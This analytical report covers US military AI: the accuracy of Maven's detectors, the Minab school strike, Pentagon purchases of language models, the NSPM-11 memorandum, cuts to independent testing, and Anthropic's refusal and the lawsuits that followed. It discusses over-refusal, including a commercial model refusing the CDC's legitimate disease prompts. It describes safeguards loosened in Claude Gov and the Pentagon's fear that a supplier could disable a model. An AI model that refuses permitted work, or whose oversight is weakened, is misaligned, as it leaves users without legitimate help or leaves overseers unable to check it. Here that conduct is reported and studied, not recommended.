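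For years, temporary research money funded the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon had already made part of Maven's work on imagery a program of record, and in March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Smart System become one too by the end of September. The number of users grew from about 20,000 in May 2025 to 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September 2026, according to CSIS and Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

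### How accurate the detectors were

Maven's team met Work's deadline and deployed its first detectors in war in December 2017. Published figures on how well these and later detectors worked come mostly from journalists. The table combines figures from Defense One (2017), a 2024 Bloomberg report, and two reviews of reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven (one in Lawfare, the other titled *Point, click, destroy*).

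| Time and place | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | Objects in drone video that the software identified correctly | About 60%, rising to about 80% within two weeks |
| Early deployments, including Somalia | Detections that were wrong | More than half |
| Afghanistan and the Philippines | Success rate of the models | 70% in Afghanistan, 30% in the Philippines |
| Army corps, by 2024 | Tanks identified correctly | Soldiers 84%; Maven about 60%, and under 30% in snow |

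A detector with a low threshold could produce the seemingly contradictory results in the first two rows. Special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they found that it sometimes detected people and vehicles. During one raid, it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed.

In the Philippines, Maven's software had to detect people against green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine, where the US shared locations that Maven had found, the software had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Speech researchers had found decades earlier that their systems also did worse in conditions unlike those they were trained on.

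These figures are out of date. Computer vision has improved a lot since 2024, and Maven's detectors have presumably improved too, but the Pentagon has not published newer figures.

Soldiers did some of the reliability work themselves. When changing weather made an algorithm worse, they told the developers, who improved it. Sometimes soldiers switched an algorithm off. Probasco regards this as justified skepticism, and it is a good sign that they felt free to do so. But they could respond only to failures they noticed. They could easily see when the software had drawn a box around a rock, but a missed truck was harder to notice because nothing on the screen marked it.

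Maven's managers also hired a company, MORSE Corporation, to test the algorithms continuously, so the Pentagon probably knows much more about errors than it has disclosed. It has never published the rates of missed objects and false alarms in different conditions, how often people approved a wrong target the software proposed, or how many civilians died per strike with and without the system. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but offers no error rates to support this.

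### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measurement of Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Smart System. Soldiers found targets, checked that they were lawful, assigned them to units and fired at practice targets. Probasco reports that about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history.

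The true saving in staff is probably less than a hundredfold, because the 2003 cell worked in a real war against people who were hiding, while the corps fired at targets its own side had set up. Even a saving several times smaller would be impressive. Probasco doesn't explain how the comparison was made, and the details of the system remain sensitive. The comparison also doesn't show whether the 20 people made more or fewer mistakes than the 2,000, because it covers only efficiency.

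The commanders asked for efficiency. General Michael Kurilla, who led the corps and later Central Command, judged the project by how efficiently it handled targets. This standard gave the developers freedom to change their plans, which Probasco thinks was important to their success. By 2024 the corps could pass a target along in under a minute, according to C4ISRNet.

Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people made them, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. That may be plenty of time to decide whether to strike a tank in an open field, but it is very little time to find out who has been using a building.

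### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used the Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. CSIS calls the first day's rate a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. Part of the increase may have come from the size of the force and from target lists that Central Command had built over decades.

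On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. Within two weeks, American officials told reporters that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible (The Intercept, *Pentagon Report*, 2026).

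The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported. US target data still described the site as military. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports.

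Press accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reprinted in the Oman Observer). Sources in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, also blamed people. They said the base was probably on a list that analysts had prepared long before the war, and that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

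The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that, according to CNN's sources, the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence, and officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency". In September, Bloomberg's sources listed excessive reliance on AI among the causes of the strike, alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. According to CCTV, some people at Central Command had expected the Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

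Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

These accounts can be reconciled, because Maven could have contributed to the strike without choosing the school. If staff believed the software was checking the age of the data, they had less reason to check it themselves. A clear statement of what the system did not check might have prevented this mistake, even if no one understood the neural network. But all of these accounts depend on unnamed officials, some of whom may have wanted to shift the blame.

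Pentagon investigators sent their findings on the Iran school strike to Central Command in April, but by July military leaders had not ordered the standard intelligence review that follows such a strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). An official told CNN that the delay was due to the need to examine failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

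### What the demand brought forward

Maven probably had less effect on detection than on the rest of the system. Companies and universities had already built good detectors for their own purposes. The Pentagon paid to adapt them to aerial images and supplied the footage and labels. Without a military buyer, somebody would still have built software that finds cars in photographs, but hardly anyone would have labeled thousands of pictures of Russian tanks.

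Military demand mattered more for combining data and for speed. Palantir built the Smart System on a platform that police forces and companies already used, so the basic idea was not new. But no civilian customer needed to connect a satellite picture to an artillery battery in under a minute. The Army tested that ability in repeated exercises, where developers sat next to the soldiers and fixed what annoyed them.

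The measurement of errors did not keep pace, at least in public. Speed is easy to measure in an exercise, but to count mistakes in a war, investigators have to find out afterward who was in each building, and the answer may embarrass the people who ordered the strike. The Pentagon also weakened independent checks as the number of users grew, by cutting its work on testing weapons and preventing harm to civilians, Toh and Ayoub report.

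Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence in Minab showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That standard may become harder to meet as the software improves, because a check that would once have taken an analyst a week can become feasible for every target.

### Whether better data could reduce harm

The case for Maven also rests on this. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made the mistake in Minab. The school had a website, and a scan of Iranian business listings found it. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. Software could compare old and new pictures of every site on a target list and search the internet for each address, which no human staff has time to do. On this view, the strike happened because the military used too little AI to check its old lists.

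The argument is plausible, and the hidden note from 2019 supports it, because the Smart System is designed to join separate databases. But if CNN's sources are right, officials in a hurry ignored a computer's warnings and went ahead, which counts against the argument. Shanahan, Maven's first director, told Albergotti that there was a risk of relying too heavily on machines and "short-circuiting critical human review".

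Whether Maven reduces harm also depends on whether commanders use it to finish the same target list sooner or to make the list longer. Suppose an air force strikes 100 targets a day, and 2% of them are mistakes. If better data cuts the rate to 1% but faster planning raises the number of strikes to 1,000 a day, mistakes rise from 2 a day to 10. If the air force was going to strike the same 1,000 targets anyway over ten days, the better data reduces total mistakes from 20 to 10.

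By November 2026 Palantir was emphasizing the protection of civilians, which TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects to the challenge the company faces in a divided Washington. Whether the software works matters more than the motive, and the Pentagon could test that fairly cheaply. It could plant errors in an exercise target list, much as DARPA planted them in software for the AI Cyber Challenge, by including bases that have since become schools or clinics. It would then count how many of these entries the software flags and how many the staff then remove.

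## Buying commercial language models, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 the Pentagon began to buy language models that AI companies had developed with private money, mostly for programmers, office workers and the general public. It had less to do with creating these models than with Maven's detectors, which it did not invent but adapted to war by supplying footage and labels.

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at first. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a later lawsuit between the company and the government. The agreement could therefore pay Anthropic at most $100 million a year on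 average.

By August 2025 Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $5 billion, so the agreement was worth at most about 2% of it. By February 2026 annualized revenue had reached $14 billion and the share was below 1%. OpenAI was taking in about $10 billion a year in mid-2025, so the full $200 million would have been about 2% of its revenue even if the Pentagon had spent it all in one year. The same amount would have been less than 0.1% of the revenue of Google's parent company, which was $350 billion in 2024. The early semiconductor industry, by contrast, depended heavily on defense buyers.

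A customer this small has little say in what a company invents, but it can ask for a special version, negotiate the terms of use and favor suppliers who deliver quickly. The Pentagon also has powers that ordinary customers lack. When it labeled Anthropic a security risk in 2026, it threatened far more revenue than the original award was worth. The company told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

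### A version that refuses less

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began to use Claude Gov, a version adapted for national security work. The federal district court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection in the commercial product. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which AI researchers call alignment. Separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy.

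Claude Gov's monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't intervene. Its usage policy also allowed uses that the commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

A civilian agency's experience shows why a government might want such changes. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble the ones the safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Public health officials see a refusal as a failure, just as they do a wrong answer, but a model that refuses less often does not necessarily give better answers.

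### The strategy of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a six-page memo setting out the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader who would report progress every month. Users were to demonstrate the first results within six months.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
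| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster and better simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Deterring enemies with changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Leading AI models for three million military and civilian staff |
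| Enterprise Agents | AI agents for office work |

None of the seven projects has reliability or testing as its main purpose, although testers could probably use the simulations from Ender's Foundry. The only mention of interpretability is the phrase "interpretable results" in the description of Project Grant.

Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". The other primary criterion was "model objectivity", by which he meant no ideological tuning. He also told officials to measure how quickly each project put AI into use, how much people used it and what effect it had on their missions. Usage and effect would largely decide which systems kept their funding. Nobody had to report an error rate, though a reliable system might do well on the required measures.

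Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". The sentence could be read as a demand for faster testing rather than less, since the same list includes data sharing and hiring, which he wanted more of. But it ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and he set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that could waive any requirement not set by law.

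The memo's best-known line is that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define alignment. Because the memo is about AI models, most readers will take the line to mean that the Pentagon should accept models that don't always do what people intend. But officials also use "alignment" for agreement among offices, so the line may have been partly about bureaucracy.

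There is a serious case for deploying new models quickly. Hegseth wrote that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day", and if that is true, a long delay leaves soldiers with a worse model. Suppose an old model makes a mistake in 4% of its summaries and its successor in 2%. An office that produces 1,000 summaries a day would avoid 20 mistakes a day by switching, so 60 extra days of testing would result in 1,200 more mistakes. The extra testing is worthwhile only if it is likely to reveal a more serious problem. For example, the new model might be better on most subjects but confuse a village that is about to be bombed with another that has a similar name.

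### What NSPM-11 adds

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a broader set of orders for the military and the intelligence agencies that replaced a Biden administration memorandum. He also wanted the latest models without delay, from several suppliers, but he made "assurance" one of four basic policies, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability.

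Under that policy, agencies must test their AI and make sure it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance under other conditions too. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior toward given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. Trump told agencies to prioritize research on all four. He also gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods, and asked for plans that would include an AI test range if Congress funded it.

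This is a much stronger demand for reliability than anything in Hegseth's strategy. But the memorandum does not mention interpretability, and an agency could monitor a model's outputs and switch it off when necessary without understanding why it produced them.

Assurance also covers the supplier's conduct. Trump ordered agencies to ensure no company could disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law allows, he told them to end contracts with companies that had "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies could grant exceptions for up to a year, for instance to test a product.

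Readers disagreed about which part of the memorandum mattered most. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, was more favorable and highlighted the memorandum's order to revise the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

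The 2023 version of that policy, Directive 3000.09, does not ban autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for many new systems, a review by senior officials. Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that.

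The directive is Pentagon policy, not law, so its protections are easier to change. The Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by law, and that power seems broad enough to cover parts of the directive. The new version's treatment of testing, as well as of human judgment, will therefore help show whether the Pentagon will require autonomous weapons to be reliable.

### Fewer people to oversee the tests

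Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that somebody independent of a weapon's developers would judge whether the weapon worked in realistic conditions. The armed services run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programs and reports the results to Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 members of the armed forces and one senior leader. He said that a review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The 2027 budget request would cut the operational testing account by two-thirds.

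No equally independent office took over the lost work. The military services still have their own test agencies, but these report to the same services that want the equipment. For language models, the Pentagon relies on its own evaluators and on the cloud companies that host the models. The federal court for the Northern District of California describes how this worked for Claude. Before each new version went into use, the cloud providers and the Pentagon checked its security and gave it prompts that resembled real tasks. They compared its answers with answers from earlier models and from people. Anthropic answered questions but did not run or supervise the evaluation.

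This is real testing by people other than the manufacturer, but it would be hard to do thoroughly in 30 days. Suppose a model summarizes intelligence about possible targets, and testers want to be 95% confident that it invents a fact in fewer than one summary in 1,000. If its true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no invented facts in n summaries would be

0.999^n

To show with 95% confidence that a model invents facts in fewer than one in 1,000 summaries, testers need roughly 3,000 summaries in a row without an invented fact. If an expert takes 20 minutes to check each one, the work takes 1,000 hours, or about six people for a month. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 in the same time would take about 60 people, more than the staff of the reduced testing office. The testers have to repeat most of this work when a new model replaces the old one.

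Software can do some of the checking, and the Pentagon may get models before their public release, which would give testers more time. The calculation also assumes that the test summaries resemble the ones soldiers will need. They may not in a new war, as Maven's developers found when their detectors were used in jungle and snow.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for the mass surveillance of Americans.

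In emails to the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's training and tests did not show that Claude was safe for autonomous killing or surveillance. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, given the consequences of a mistake. It also thought that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company added that giving up its limits on these uses would contradict its values.

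Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

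The Pentagon's position is partly reasonable. Elected leaders and their appointees are responsible for how the country fights, and an officer in the middle of an operation should not have to work out what a supplier's contract allows. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post about a later ruling. Amodei had told the Pentagon before it acted that Anthropic did not object to that use.

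Amodei refused the new terms on February 26, saying that some uses were "simply outside the bounds" of what current technology can do safely and reliably. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions.

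On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In a supporting memo, Michael called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic might disable it during a war. Yet on March 4 Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. If Altman was right, the Pentagon would accept some limits as long as a supplier did not claim the right to interpret them.

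### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results within a month.

| | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on military purchasing (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
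| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | It cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has it | It shapes each new version through training |

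The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. But the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the court found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. The judge also noted that the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work.

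In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped the model from doing some tasks for government users, and that the Pentagon could not be sure it would "perform as needed and intended". Anthropic's good intentions did not matter under the broader law. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority accepted that the company might have no remote "kill switch", but wrote that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

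This argument depends partly on the Pentagon's own hurry. A buyer that wants every new model within 30 days has to trust the supplier each time or be able to test very quickly. It would have less reason to worry about what the supplier might do next if it tested one model carefully and kept it for five years.

Interpretability also came up in court. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao said of Claude, "This is a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon used this opacity as a reason to exclude Anthropic, but the models it buys from Anthropic's competitors are black boxes too. If nobody can look inside a model to see how it will behave, that is a good reason to fund interpretability research or to limit what any such model may do.

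Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and becoming a security threat. CCIA, a technology industry association, also refers to greater uncertainty for contractors in the title of its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

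Neither dispute had been resolved by autumn. In April, the government had appealed an injunction in the California case, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed several similar rulings since 2018. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

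### Will the military insist on reliability?

There is some evidence that militaries demand reliable AI, as one might expect, since their own people can die when a system fails. NSPM-11 makes reliability a condition of use and a research priority. The Pentagon tested each version of Claude before using it, and DARPA is paying for tools to attack military AI in realistic trials. Soldiers also switched off Maven detectors that did not work.

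Most of this evidence concerns orders and procedures. To show that the demand is effective, the Pentagon would have to reject or delay models that failed its tests, or pay more for ones that did better. It could publish such cases without revealing much about its operations.

The evidence that the Pentagon is putting speed ahead of reliability is more concrete. Hegseth set a numerical target for fast delivery and made meeting it a condition of purchase, while the Pentagon halved the staff of its independent testing office. He also created a board that can waive requirements, though not tests that Congress has written into law. These changes don't prove that the models in use have become less reliable. The models may well have improved, because the companies also have civilian customers who dislike mistakes.

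But civilian customers do not ask for everything a military needs. A bank wants a model that reads contracts correctly, and the Pentagon can benefit from that work without funding it. No bank will pay to find out whether a model can tell a surrendering soldier from one reaching for a weapon. If the Pentagon neither funds that research nor gives its testers time to check the result, commercial development is unlikely to make up for it.

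Reliability also means something different in each reading. The Pentagon wants models that are available in a war, do what users ask and cannot be switched off by a supplier. It fought Anthropic in two courts over this. It has shown less urgency about whether models answer correctly in rare, dangerous situations, which was the concern Anthropic raised about autonomous weapons.

The dispute may also make suppliers less candid. A company that tells the Pentagon its model is not ready for some task gives it useful information about the model's reliability, even if the company is wrong to insist on a contractual ban. After Anthropic's exclusion, a competitor with similar doubts has a reason to keep them out of contract negotiations. The Pentagon would then depend more on its own testers to find the model's limits.

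## Would the same research have happened anyway?

Shakey, the speech tests, the driverless races and Maven all had the Pentagon behind them, which makes them a poor guide to how much the Pentagon mattered. Suppose that 40 of 100 promising lines of AI research had military money and 60 did not, and that half of each group led to something useful. Anyone who studied only the 20 military successes would find a program manager in every story, although the money had made no difference to the odds. (It might still have helped, if the military had picked the harder problems.)

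Two of the cases allow a partial comparison between military and commercial support, and they suggest opposite answers. IBM decided against broad support for AI around 1960, shortly before ARPA turned a few small projects into a discipline. But IBM kept developing statistical speech recognition after DARPA stopped paying for it.

### The physicists and their patron

Historians of physics have argued about military influence since the 1980s. Physics is an extreme case, because the military supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98% in 1954. These figures are from the historian Paul Forman, and Kaiser (2020) presents them to MIT students in *Physics in the 20th Century*.

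Forman argued in 1987 that military funding changed what physicists did. According to a 2022 summary in La Vie des idées, he thought they had set out to understand the laws of nature but came to prize technical feats and "gadgets" instead. They felt free because they chose their own problems, but Forman called this "the illusion of autonomy" (quoted in Wang, *The politics of big science in the Cold War*).

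America had almost no civilian-funded physics to use as a comparison, so Forman looked to Europe. According to *Science after 1940* (Hashimoto 1998), a survey of the debate, he cited a comparison of American and European atomic physics and attributed the Americans' practical, instrument-centered style to their work on weapons. But European laboratories were also much poorer after the war, so the difference in style may partly reflect which instruments physicists could afford.

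In *Cold war and hot physics*, Daniel Kevles agreed that defense agencies were the main patrons of American science between 1945 and 1957, but he disputed that physics had a true course for them to distort. A few subjects, such as particle physics, follow an inner logic toward deeper understanding, but practical uses shape many others. Engineers needed fluid mechanics for ships, airplanes and missiles, and it is hard to say what the subject would look like without those uses. Wang reports that Kevles also believed most physicists welcomed their place in the national security system.

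Kevles is right that no patron is neutral, but the question about AI doesn't require a pure science as a baseline. We only need to ask whether a different patron, such as a health agency or a carmaker, would have paid for different research. The physicists' contentment is also weak evidence that their patron didn't steer them, since people can enjoy work they were steered toward.

Roger Geiger, a historian of universities, thought both sides had neglected the scale of research. He conceded that military support may have distorted university research, but argued that without it research "would have remained a far smaller enterprise", in a passage Hashimoto quotes. He also complained that historians had focused too much on MIT and Stanford. From 1967 to 1971, a Pentagon program called THEMIS spread $94 million over 82 institutions, and a college with one small grant probably felt the military's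 influence differently than MIT or Stanford did.

Geiger's argument matters for research on reliability. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 30 of whom study why systems fail. A military sponsor then pays for another 900, of whom 90 study failures. The share of researchers who study failures falls from 30% to 12%, but their number rises from 30 to 120.

More recently, Naomi Oreskes asked whether Navy money had affected the content of oceanography. Watkins and Ohnesorge, reviewing her book *Science on a Mission* under the same title, report that her short answer is yes and that she makes a careful case for it. Her subtitle refers to what we "do and don't know about the ocean". What we don't know is much harder to study, because a historian can look up a project the Navy paid for but not one that nobody proposed.

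### Freedom in computing

Two books from 1996 disagree in a similar way about computers. Paul Edwards's *The Closed World* argues that the military's wish to watch and control the whole globe from a central point shaped both computers and ideas about the mind. One of his main examples is Whirlwind, which MIT engineers began in the 1940s as part of a flight simulator for the Navy. It became the basis of an air defense network that took in radar data and guided fighters toward Soviet bombers. That work required a computer that could respond at once, while most early machines ran jobs in batches.

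Edwards finds the same outlook in psychology and early AI. In a passage that Widder and colleagues quote, he writes that cognitive psychology "reconstructed both humans and animals as cybernetic machines and digital computers". Cybernetics is the study of systems that correct themselves by feedback. In an air defense network, operators are components that receive and send signals, and a researcher who works on such networks may come to think of minds the same way.

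Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill's *Transforming Computer Technology*, which grew out of a DARPA-sponsored history, covers IPTO from 1962 to 1986 and puts more weight on the researchers' freedom. IPTO drew its tiny staff largely from the research community it funded, and it gave talented groups long contracts with little interference. In Norberg and O'Neill's account, the directors kept the military purpose in mind when they chose which fields to support, but mostly left the methods to the researchers.

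The two accounts can both be true. Shakey's builders were free to put planning ahead of vision, while the Pentagon largely determined how many Americans could make a living working on intelligent robots. Similarly, a university that offers scholarships only in chemistry can let every student choose a topic and still end up with more chemists and fewer historians.

In the case Edwards describes, it is harder to tell whether civilians would have wanted the same computers anyway. Hashimoto notes that IBM turned Whirlwind's technology into a very profitable airline reservation system. Booking clerks need to know immediately whether a seat is free, so somebody would probably have paid for a computer that responds that quickly, though perhaps some years later. Edwards also describes Whirlwind's engineers thinking up military uses for a machine they already wanted to build, which makes it difficult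 to say whether the military or the engineers set the direction of the work.

### Whether defense research crowds out private research

Attempts to measure the effect of military research have produced conflicting results. In the 1960s a Pentagon review called Project Hindsight traced the history of various weapons and concluded that basic research had contributed little. Another review, TRACES, used a similar method and found that basic research had contributed more. Hashimoto suspects that such studies tend to reach the conclusions their clients want.

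*The Militarization of High Technology*, a 1984 book edited by John Tirman, argued that military projects took good researchers and equipment away from civilian industry, and that secrecy kept the researchers ignorant of one another's work. If these were the main effects, companies' own research should shrink in industries where defense research grows.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) tested this with data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French companies. It examined how much companies spent on research after government funding changed. A simple comparison could mislead because governments may favor industries that are growing anyway, so the study used the part of the funding change that could be predicted from defense budgets, which rise and fall largely for political and military reasons.

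Suppose a country raises its defense research budget by $1 billion after a terrorist attack. If aerospace usually gets 40% of that budget and chemicals 5%, one would expect aerospace to get an extra $400 million and chemicals an extra $50 million, regardless of either industry's prospects. If companies' own research then grows faster in aerospace than in chemicals, and the same thing happens in many countries and years, the defense money is the likely cause.

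A 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own by roughly 5%. In an industry where the government spends $100 million and companies spend $400 million, an extra $10 million from the government would lead companies to spend about $20 million more.

Defense money probably adds to the total amount of research in the industries it reaches, though it may draw scientists away from other industries. The totals don't show what the research is about. A company that hires 50 engineers to make a missile fly farther looks the same in these data as one that hires 50 to find out why it misses its target.

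### Topics the Air Force chose and topics it left open

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) came closer to the question of direction in *Opening up Military Innovation*, a study of the Air Force's program of research awards for small companies. The Air Force traditionally specified what it wanted, in topics such as "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

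Three officials scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force funded the best ones until it ran out of money. A company that just made the cutoff is likely to resemble one that just missed it, so the near misses show roughly what would have happened to the winners without the award. Few studies of military research funding can estimate this as closely.

The main sample had 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won one of these awards before. The table shows, in percentage points, how much winning changed a company's chances of various later successes.

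| Later success | Effect of an open award | Effect of an award on a specified topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contract outside the program | +11.4 | −8.6, which could be chance |
| Venture capital investment | +12 | None |
| Patent | +8.9 | Possibly negative |
| Unusually original patent | +7 | None |
| More awards from the same program | None | Probably positive |

By these measures, companies that won a specified topic would have done about as well without the award, though it may have made them better at winning more awards. Each received about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for an open award.

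When Howell and colleagues looked only at 507 companies that had applied to both open and traditional competitions, they found that an open award still raised the chance of a later Pentagon contract by about 15 percentage points. This comparison matters because open competitions might simply have attracted better companies, and they did attract younger ones with closer ties to places like Silicon Valley. Within the traditional competitions, awards on vaguer topics led to more patents than awards on narrow ones.

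This is evidence against the simple view that the military gets a capability sooner by ordering it. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the measures favor companies that grow. A small firm that developed exactly the material the Air Force had asked for, but sold it only to a larger contractor, would count as a failure. Rathje also worked for the Air Force, and the results favor its reform, although the comparison with near misses leaves little room for bias.

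Anduril, which makes military software and drones, is the best-known company to enter through an open award. It won its first government contract that way in 2019 and had at least $756 million in contracts by the end of 2023. Anduril already had venture capital and had been founded to sell to the military, so it might well have succeeded without the award.

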